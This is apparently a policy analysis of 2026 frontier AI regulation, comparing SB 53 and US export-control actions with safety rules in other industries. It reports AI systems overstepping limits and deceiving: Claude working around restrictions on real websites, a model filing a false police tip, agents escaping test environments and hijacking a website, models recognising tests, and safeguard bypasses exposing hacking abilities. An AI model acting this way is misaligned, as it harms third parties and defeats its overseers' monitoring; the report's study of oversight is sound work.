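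The suit shows that AI companies face legal risk, but it is weak evidence for SB 53. States can sue over deception and public nuisance under much older laws, and it is unclear how much the case relies on SB 53, if at all. Alabama, which is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law, had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). A private plaintiff in Hawaii has brought a similar suit. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* explains that he wants a court to pause OpenAI's products in the state until the company carries out its published safety policy and restores an earlier promise to spend 20 percent of its resources on alignment and safety research.

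A published policy could still help in such cases, even if breaking it carries no penalty of its own. If a company tells the public that it takes a precaution and then doesn't, the policy becomes evidence of deception. Companies therefore have a reason to follow their policies, but also another reason to promise less in them.

### What incident reports deliver

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

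In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police learned of it about two months later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to October reports in Fortune and The Business Times.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the tip. Nobody was hurt, the model had deceived the police rather than its developer, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not meet the law's computing threshold. The police still had an obvious interest in knowing, because a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or led them to an innocent person.

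A stricter deadline would not have solved the problem. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, but the period starts when they discover it. A company that takes 60 days to notice an incident and reports it 15 days later has obeyed the law, although the authorities have waited 75 days. Reducing the limit to three days would still leave them waiting 63. They would hear much sooner only if the company monitored its agents better, which is a safeguard and not a reporting duty. The developer's monitoring was also weak in the Hugging Face breach, where the victim noticed the attack first.

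The October disclosures were useful because they collected cases in which Claude evaded restrictions. Together, these cases show a pattern that other developers and regulators can look for, whereas a single false tip would look like an oddity. Anthropic also changed its practice. But it was investigating itself, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it found every case. OpenAI's record gives some reason to doubt voluntary disclosure. The company explained the Hugging Face breach within days, faster than SB 53 would have required, but in September Reuters linked it to an undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

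Lawmakers have learned a lot from these events, as California's working group hoped, but mostly from sources other than SB 53's incident reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and better manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

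Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in companies' policies as a choice California has yet to make. More detail would make a breach easier to prove. Incident reports could also be more detailed. Arnold and Llerena point out that the present law requires little more in a report than the date and a short summary, from which officials could not have learned how the agents escaped or how long OpenAI took to notice. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and would give an agency the power to demand details.

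ZwillGen says California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents from January 2027, which will provide the state's first official figures. The summary will combine the reports and omit companies' names, so customers and investors will not be able to use it to compare developers. As the office currently reads the law, it would not have to include a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

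## What rules in other dangerous industries achieved

Frontier AI laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on serious accidents. Factories, oil platforms, aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors have operated under comparable rules for decades, and economists and official inquiries have examined some of the results. The evidence is best for common harms such as food poisoning, because there are enough cases to count. For rare disasters, the evidence is mostly inquiries into what went wrong.

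### Plans to reduce toxic chemicals

By the end of the 1990s, 14 American states had passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Under the Massachusetts law, described in *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), a factory had to analyse where it used toxic chemicals and write a plan to use less of them. A state-authorised planner had to certify the plan. The law did not require the factory to carry out the plan or to reach any target.

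Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to see whether such laws worked. Comparing each plant before and after its state's law would have been misleading, because prices, technology and federal rules were changing as well. Bennear instead used the fact that only some states had these laws:

*effect of the law = change at plants with the law − change at plants without it*

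For example, if releases fell by 30 percent at plants with a planning law and by 20 percent at the others, the law's estimated effect would be a reduction of 10 percentage points. Bennear found that plants subject to the laws reduced their total releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

This is good evidence that making companies plan can change what they do, even if they are not required to follow the plan. But the comparison assumes that plants in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace, and states that pass environmental laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution. The plants also reported their own releases. This matters because *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention programmes, found that plants responded to fees and to penalties for not reporting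 only when regulators could easily monitor the chemical.

The benefits may not last. The National Academies, citing Bennear among others, warn that once managers at some firms have dealt with the easier problems, planning turns into a paperwork exercise, which people in the offshore oil industry call "pencil-whipping". The gains from individual projects can also fade. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* estimates that the average project to cut pollution at source reduced releases of the targeted chemicals by 9 to 16 percent in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control had no detectable effect. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?*, which covers techniques that plants adopted voluntarily between 1991 and 2001, found that the effect faded within four to five years unless plants kept adopting new techniques.

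Some firms also avoided the rules. A separate requirement called for risk-management plans at sites with hazardous chemicals. According to the National Academies, some smaller firms moved chemicals elsewhere to stay below the legal threshold, and stored some of them unsafely. An AI developer might similarly design its training to stay below a computing threshold.

SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts law in one respect, because it requires large developers to follow their policies. But Massachusetts factories had another reason to take planning seriously. Coglianese and Nash explain that industry accepted the law to avoid outright bans on toxic chemicals. Managers could also weigh the chemicals they used to see whether the plan was working, whereas a developer has no comparable measure of how close its model is to causing a catastrophe.

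Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that management-based rules can suit firms that differ widely and whose results are hard to monitor. Frontier developers' results are hard to monitor, but the developers do not differ much from one another. Nash, in *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, suggested planning rules for nanomaterials, whose risks were not yet known. That case is closer to the one for frontier AI. Such rules would at least produce information and direct managers' attention to the hazard. Bennear's results cannot confirm this, since they concern chemicals already known to be toxic.

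### Food-safety plans for juice and oysters

Food regulators use a planning method called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. A company works out where contamination could enter its process, finds the steps where it can prevent or remove the contamination, and monitors those steps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the method to fruit juice in 2001, after a series of disease outbreaks.

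*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs. The paper uses national data on food poisoning from 1998 to 2008 and the same kind of comparison as Bennear. Coglianese and Crum cite the result to support management-based rules for AI.

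However, the juice rule required much more than a plan. FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001) records that the proposed rule already included a performance standard, a "5-log" reduction in the relevant pathogen. This is a 100,000-fold reduction, so a batch that might contain ten million bacteria must end up with no more than 100. An association of food processors told Just Food that the final rule would clearly require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment. The association had wanted the FDA to require treatment for all juice, which it thought would work better than planning alone.

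The standard allowed different methods. Vojdani and colleagues (2008) list ultraviolet light, high pressure and ozone among the alternatives. In the studies they reviewed, ozone reduced bacteria in cider and orange juice by between about 16,000-fold and a million-fold, so only some ozone treatments would meet the standard.

Minor and Parrett's estimate therefore measures the whole package, so it doesn't show how many illnesses the planning itself prevented. The FDA had also required warning labels on untreated juice since 1998, which may have changed what people drank. An annual average also doesn't show whether the effect was fading. The smallest producers did not have to comply until 2004, so the data cover less than five years of their experience with the rule.

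The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account of these rules, argues that HACCP's planning requirement failed for raw oysters because companies could not remove the contamination at any point in the process. According to the paper, illnesses from oysters had almost doubled by 2011. The increase does not prove that the rule was useless, because illnesses might have risen even faster without it, but the explanation makes sense, since companies cannot plan to use a treatment that does not exist.

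Frontier AI poses both sorts of risk. Filters against requests for weapons advice are a little like pasteurisation, because a developer can measure how many attacks get through and a regulator could set a limit. Preventing a model from deceiving its developer is more like making a raw oyster safe. The comparison with pasteurisation is imperfect because users, unlike bacteria, look for ways around the safeguard.

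### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas ignited on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and fitted a temporary cover. The night shift did not know this, and when they started the pump, gas escaped. The platform had a system of written permits that should have warned them, but staff did not follow it properly.

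The judge Lord Cullen led a public inquiry, which reported in 1990. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before the disaster without finding these weaknesses, and Cullen thought the inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety. He recommended that every operator write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that it had identified and adequately controlled the hazards that could cause a major accident. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator had to get the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, to accept its safety case before it could operate.

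The government required a specific safety feature as well as safety cases. In 1989, before Cullen had finished his inquiry, it mandated emergency shutdown valves on pipelines connected to offshore platforms, because gas from the pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha. Engineers already understood that danger, whereas safety cases were meant to find causes of accidents that they did not yet understand.

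No accident on a British platform since then has killed nearly as many people. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the rule. All British platforms came under the new system together, so there was no comparison group, and companies had every reason to improve after such a disaster anyway. Luck is also a real possibility. If disasters strike independently at a constant average rate, then:

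*chance of no disaster = e^(−years observed ÷ average years between disasters)*

Suppose the old rules would have allowed one disaster of this size every 30 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would still be about 33 percent. That chance would fall to 5 percent only over a period of about 90 years.

When the United States made safety management compulsory offshore, many drilling contractors already had similar systems because they worked in other countries that required them. The National Academies note that this also makes it hard for researchers to tell what the American rule added. Frontier developers are in much the same position, because they must satisfy both California and the European Union and had written voluntary policies before either law took effect.

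An offshore safety case has two advantages that an AI safety policy lacks. First, engineers know how gas spreads, how hot it burns and how long a steel wall will withstand the fire, so an operator can calculate much of the argument and a regulator can check the calculation. An AI developer has no comparable theory of when a model might deceive people. Second, the platform stays in place, whereas a developer might replace a model before the regulator has finished reading the safety case for it. AI law could still adopt the British requirement that an operator persuade the regulator before starting work. Under SB 53, the developer publishes its reasoning and goes ahead.

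### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can miss a serious danger if the thinking behind it is poor. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The danger had been part of the design for years, and the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, should have exposed it but did not.

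Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written most of it. BAE left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's team managed the work badly. An independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, supported the safety case without reading BAE's reports.

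Haddon-Cave traced these failures partly to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for faults, and writing the safety case became a matter of completing documents. Haddon-Cave still wanted the military to use safety cases, but shorter and clearer ones written by people who knew the aircraft. The government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

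Most of this applies directly to AI. A developer that has released several models without a catastrophe may assume the next one is safe too, and its staff may treat the safety report as one more task before a launch. An outside evaluator helps only if it examines the evidence. The proposals for independent verification would be stronger if they required evaluators to repeat some of the developer's tests.

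But one bad safety case does not show how often safety cases fail. Inquiries follow accidents, and nobody holds a comparable inquiry when a safety case leads an engineer to fix a fault. Coglianese and Nash review larger studies of environmental management systems, which give a more balanced picture. British facilities with such systems kept better records and trained more staff than similar facilities without them, but had no fewer accidents. Other studies, including some of American electronics plants and large corporations, found lower toxic emissions. Coglianese and Nash think the evidence increasingly suggests that these systems improve environmental performance, but warn that the companies that adopt them may do better simply because they care more about the environment.

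### Car safety standards and the airbag test

Rules requiring specific safety features have their best record in road safety. In 2015 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published an estimate by its statistician Charles Kahane that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Kahane based the total on separate studies of each technology, many of which compared deaths in cars made just before and just after manufacturers introduced it. These cars were otherwise similar and shared the same roads, so the comparison removed much of the effect of better driving and better hospitals.

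The federal rules did not save all of those lives, because the total includes people saved by features that manufacturers added voluntarily, sometimes years before a rule required them. A required feature may also do little until people use it. New American cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but only about 14 percent of people wore them in the early 1980s. States then began to pass laws requiring drivers to wear them, and by 2012, 86 percent of people did. An AI developer could likewise install a shutdown mechanism and never give anyone the authority to use it.

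Airbags show how a badly chosen test can distort a good safeguard. In the government's main crash test, a car hit a barrier at 30 miles an hour carrying an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. The airbag had to inflate very fast and forcefully to stop the dummy from hitting the dashboard. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year, and manufacturers fitted bags that passed this test.

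Those bags could kill a child, or a small adult sitting close to the steering wheel, in an otherwise harmless collision. The agency attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most of the passengers killed were children, and most of the victims were not properly belted. Kahane estimates that frontal airbags saved 42,856 lives up to 2012, well over 100 times the number of deaths attributed to them. But the bags mostly saved people other than children, and the early passenger bags probably did young children more harm than good.

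The government corrected the rule in stages. In 1997 it allowed an easier test so that manufacturers could make airbags less forceful. In 2000 it added tests with dummies representing a baby, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman, and lowered the speed of the crash test for dummies without seat belts. Manufacturers had until 2006 to comply fully. The agency later found that the less forceful airbags killed far fewer children than the earlier ones and protected adults about as well.

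The mistake was more in the test than in the decision to require an airbag. Standards for medicine packaging can have a similar problem. The National Academies point out that a manufacturer can pass a test of whether children can open a bottle by making one that adults can't open either. China's limit on how often an AI model may refuse legitimate questions guards against the same kind of mistake.

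It is much less certain that AI regulators could correct a bad test as successfully. Investigators could examine each low-speed crash and see that the airbag had caused the death. They could compare these crashes with tens of thousands of fatal crashes a year, and car designs changed slowly enough for a new test to remain useful. The airbags killed hundreds of people while officials learned from the error. If a test for frontier models encouraged a dangerous design, the first clear evidence might be a disaster that killed far more people than the airbags did.

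### Nuclear rules written for one kind of reactor

Most American nuclear plants use ordinary water to cool the reactor, and the government wrote its main safety rules around them. The general design criteria of 1971 apply to water-cooled plants and offer only guidance for other types. A narrower rule on emergency cooling covers reactors with uranium oxide pellets inside tubes of particular zirconium alloys. The tubes must stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit if the reactor loses coolant in an accident. That limit can't apply to a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, because it has no such tubes.

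This approach has clear advantages for the plants it was written for. The temperature limit is based on a known way the metal fails, and a regulator can check a calculation against experiments. But detailed rules also focused attention on the accidents that the people who wrote them had in mind. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Regulators and plant designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but this accident began with an ordinary fault and a relief valve that stuck open. Operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the industry had come to equate obeying the rules with being safe, and that such long and complex regulations could themselves make plants less safe.

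Replacing the rules has been slow. Engineers had known for four decades that the old criteria did not fit other designs when Congress, in January 2019, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until the end of 2027 to create a licensing framework open to any reactor technology. The commission published a proposed version, called Part 53, nearly six years later, in October 2024.

Companies could still seek approval for other designs under the old rules, because the commission can grant exemptions. In December 2023 it approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. Hermes was the first reactor not cooled by water that the commission had approved in more than 50 years. The rules probably explain only part of that gap. American utilities ordered hardly any reactors of any type after the 1970s, because construction was expensive and demand for electricity grew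 more slowly than expected. No one has a good estimate of how many alternative reactors companies would have built under neutral rules.

The nuclear rules are the strongest historical support for Anthropic's worry about lock-in, and the danger is greater for AI in one way, because developers change their methods in months rather than decades. But the nuclear rules became a barrier because they described a particular reactor in detail. A requirement to protect model weights, or to be able to halt a training run, does not depend on a particular model in the same way. The comparison is evidence against mandating training methods or forms of monitoring that only work on today's models.

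### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the usual example of a rule that forced an industry to invent something. Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, and the same cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. No manufacturer had a car ready for mass production that could meet these limits. Companies had shown little urgency until then, and in 1969 the Justice Department had accused the largest of them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting it.

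Most 1975 cars had a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. But manufacturers were far from meeting the original timetable and won a series of delays from the Environmental Protection Agency and Congress.

| Pollutant | Original deadline for the 90 percent cut (model year) | When the limit took effect nationally (model year) |
|---|---|---|
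| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1994 |

The law worked, but late. New cars now emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than cars of the 1960s. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, but it seems very unlikely that manufacturers would have fitted converters on this scale without a rule, since drivers pay for a device that mostly benefits other people. Lead in petrol ruined the converters, so the government also had to regulate the fuel industry, and from 1974 it required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol.

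Strict performance standards can restrict a company's choices almost as much as a feature mandate. According to the National Academies, when the agency cut an emissions limit by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine manufacturers had to use catalytic treatment because nothing else available would meet the limit. Unlike a feature mandate, though, a performance standard lets a company switch if someone later invents a better method.

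Less demanding rules sometimes achieve little. Federal limits on toxic air pollution from factories are generally based on what the best-performing plants in an industry already achieve. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* found that paper mills cut their emissions by less than the government had projected, and that three other industries showed little or no reduction beyond what would have happened anyway. An AI law that made the leading developers' current practices the minimum could have the same problem, because it would change nothing at the companies that matter most.

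Testing was a weakness here too. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. AI models can also recognise tests, and may do so even if nobody at the company designed them to, so regulators would need evidence from ordinary use as well as from tests.

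Russell's hope that red lines would force safety research depends on whether AI safety is as far along as exhaust control was in 1970. The basic chemistry was already known by then, and an inventor had patented a catalytic converter in the 1950s. Engineers still had to make one that was cheap and lasted for years. Some AI safeguards, such as stronger filters and better security for model weights, are at that stage. No one has a comparable prototype for giving a model reliably good aims.

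Congress could also extend its deadlines and still fix the problem later. The extra years of pollution made people ill and shortened lives, but the air began to clear as owners replaced their cars. If legislators set a deadline for controlling a dangerous AI system and then let companies release it anyway, the companies might not get a chance to fix the problem in a later model. Enforcing the deadline would mean keeping the product off the market, which Congress was unwilling to do to the car industry.

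### What the comparison cannot settle

None of these studies compares a planning rule with a feature mandate for the same hazard. Bennear compared planning with no planning, and Kahane estimated deaths with and without a technology. Seat belts have a better record than factory plans partly because they are a simple answer to a well-understood problem. Regulators tend to choose planning rules when they lack such an answer, so the weaker results of planning rules may reflect harder problems rather than a worse kind of rule.

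Researchers will struggle to run a better comparison for frontier AI because there are so few developers and nearly all of them are under the same laws. Even if California required a shutdown mechanism and New York didn't, the companies would probably use the same mechanism in both states.

Counting smaller accidents could help, but only if they have the same causes as the large ones. The National Academies warn that an offshore operator can reduce ordinary workplace injuries with little effect on the risk of an explosion. Similarly, an AI company could reduce offensive answers without making a catastrophe less likely. The US offshore regulator has therefore set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, run by a separate statistics agency, hoping to find events that are common enough to count and closely connected to disasters. For AI, such events might include escapes from test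 environments and disabled monitoring. Researchers would still have to show that fewer of these events meant a lower risk of catastrophe, and they have no AI catastrophes to check this against.

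## Whether governments can write and update technical rules well

American regulators took years to correct their airbag test, although they had thousands of crashes to learn from. An authority writing rules for frontier AI would have less evidence and less time. Critics doubt that it would know enough to write good rules, that it could revise them before they became outdated, and that officials would apply them without favouring friends or punishing enemies. These doubts need separate answers, because hiring better scientists would not prevent political abuse, and a fair agency can still be slow.

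### What public bodies can do

Anthropic feared in 2024 that a new Californian agency would have no firsthand experience of frontier models. Britain has dealt with that problem by hiring people with such experience. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and companies let it test leading models before release.

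The AI Security Institute already produces the kind of evidence legislators need when deciding whether to require a specific safeguard. In October 2026, it reported that removing dangerous material from training data was effective at protecting biological models whose developers publish the weights, but that further training might undo the protection.

In July the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The result depends on how much computation the tester uses, so a rule that sets a pass mark for hacking ability would also have to specify that amount.

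That could become a problem for public bodies. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion over three years, nearly 40 times the institute's budget for the same period. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the institute needs only enough money for the expensive tests. It is also not a regulator, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

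The European Union has more power but fewer specialists available for this work. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of the most capable models, test the models itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also promote AI in Europe and help run the rest of the AI Act. That year the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing severe risks.

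In the United States, the main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public results. Funding has also been short. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, about a ninth of what the British institute now receives each year.

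Governments can therefore acquire enough expertise to test a model and to judge some safeguards. Keeping that expertise is harder, since companies recruit from the same small group of people. One person who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hiring also will not help where the science is missing, as with training a model to have good aims.

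### How long it takes to change a rule

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 before the end of that month. The last column of the table is based on a slightly slower pace of one leading model every two months.

| Instrument | Example | Time taken | Leading models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | California, from the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 until SB 53 took effect in January 2026 | 15 months | 7 or 8 |
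| EU statute | AI Act, from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024 | 39 months | about 20 |
| Agency rule | US export controls on AI chips, from the first version in October 2022 to a major revision in October 2023 | 12 months | 6 |
| Technical standard | EU AI Act standards, from the Commission's request in May 2023 to the first draft for public comment in October 2025 | 29 months, with the standard still unfinished | more than 14 |
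| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models, from September 2024 to July 2025 | 9 months | 4 or 5 |
| Executive framework | US voluntary framework, from June to August 2026 | 2 months | 1 |

The chip rule was unusually quick for an American regulation. The Commerce Department based its 2022 limits partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a chip just below that limit, and the department took a year to close the gap. It could move that fast because export rules are exempt from the usual round of public comment. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office studied 16 ordinary federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. At the 2026 pace, developers would release about 24 leading models in four years.

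The EU's worst delay has been in writing technical standards. The AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and leaves European standards bodies to work out the details. Those bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties that relied on the standards by up to 16 months. Committees of volunteers, many from the affected companies, had to agree on the text. A standards body may be a poor choice for writing a rule that must change often, even if it has plenty of expertise.

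The code of practice for general-purpose models was only about two months late. It was faster partly because it is voluntary, so its drafters did not need every company's consent. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act's binding duties still apply to it, and it has to show compliance some other way.

These delays matter most for rules that describe today's models. A set of questions for testing biological knowledge might be outdated within two model releases. A legislature can put lasting duties, such as protecting model weights, in the statute and leave the test questions to someone who can replace them in a week. China's standard similarly leaves its question banks to assessors.

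Rules made quickly also tend to disappear quickly. President Biden's executive order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Governments usually save time by leaving out people who might object, such as legislators, the public or the affected companies. The fastest American action of 2026 was a private letter that gave one company 90 minutes to comply.

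### The American interventions of 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The order said that nothing in this part authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

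Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, soon afterwards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way around those safeguards that exposed the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers. The company would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

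Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessment, and that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models.

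On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, after the government asked it to limit the release. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

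The Commerce Department ended the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. A week later, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a wide launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

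The administration finished its voluntary framework around 1 August and did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the text a month later. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework itself.

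### Why critics call it licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that a series of government steps, none sufficient alone, added up to a licensing system. The government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after it saw the government force a rival's models off the market. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

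Kessler's testimony supports Conner. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, and Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not. A company that hears this from the official in charge of export controls has good reason to treat the framework as compulsory.

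American practice still differs from formal licensing. No law makes it an offence to release a frontier model without permission, and the restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The companies also lacked the protections of an ordinary licensing system, which would give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get a model approved. The evidence comes from only two companies in one month, but it suggests that "licensing in practice" is a fair description for models with strong hacking abilities.

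The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

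The department's best argument may be that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers to copy some of its abilities. The Harvard essay replies that the rules do not treat giving a foreign national a machine-readable program as a release, although a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

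### Whether published rules would restrain officials

If the Commerce Department had published a test in May that set how well a model's safeguards must resist attack, Anthropic could have run it before releasing Fable 5, and outsiders could have checked whether GPT-5.6 faced the same test. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of open rules that treat everyone alike. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish an export control stating which technical thresholds concern it.

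Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". If officials publish a threshold, a company can design a product to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the A800. But the present secrecy mostly keeps the rules from smaller developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the framework and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Officials could publish the pass mark and the method while keeping the test questions confidential, as examiners do.

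Precise rules leave less room for abuse than broad ones. If the law lets officials block any model that poses an "unacceptable risk", an official who wants to punish a company can nearly always find a risk that qualifies. If the law instead allows at most five in 1,000 attacks to succeed under a published protocol, the official would have to misreport a number, and a second laboratory could repeat the test. The danger of political abuse is therefore a reason to prefer a specific mandate to a vague power, although people usually raise it as an objection to technical mandates.

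Technical rules could also extend government power. The government's weak legal position now restrains it, and a statute authorising technical standards would remove that restraint. Officials could then choose tests that suit a favoured company, or add requirements that have little to do with catastrophe. China's standard for generative AI, which covers subversion of the socialist system, shows how political content can enter a technical document. Conner fears that the American government might secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, and points to an executive order against "woke AI".

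The administration's history with Anthropic makes the fear more reasonable. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. He accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it was legitimate.

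If officials could ignore the published technical rules and stop a model by sending another letter, the rules would only give them a second way to stop it. A statute would also have to bar officials from stopping models by other means, as the FRONTIER Act would do for catastrophic risk.

### Dividing the work

Most proposals have the legislature set the aims and someone else write the details. They differ over who should write the details and who should check the result.

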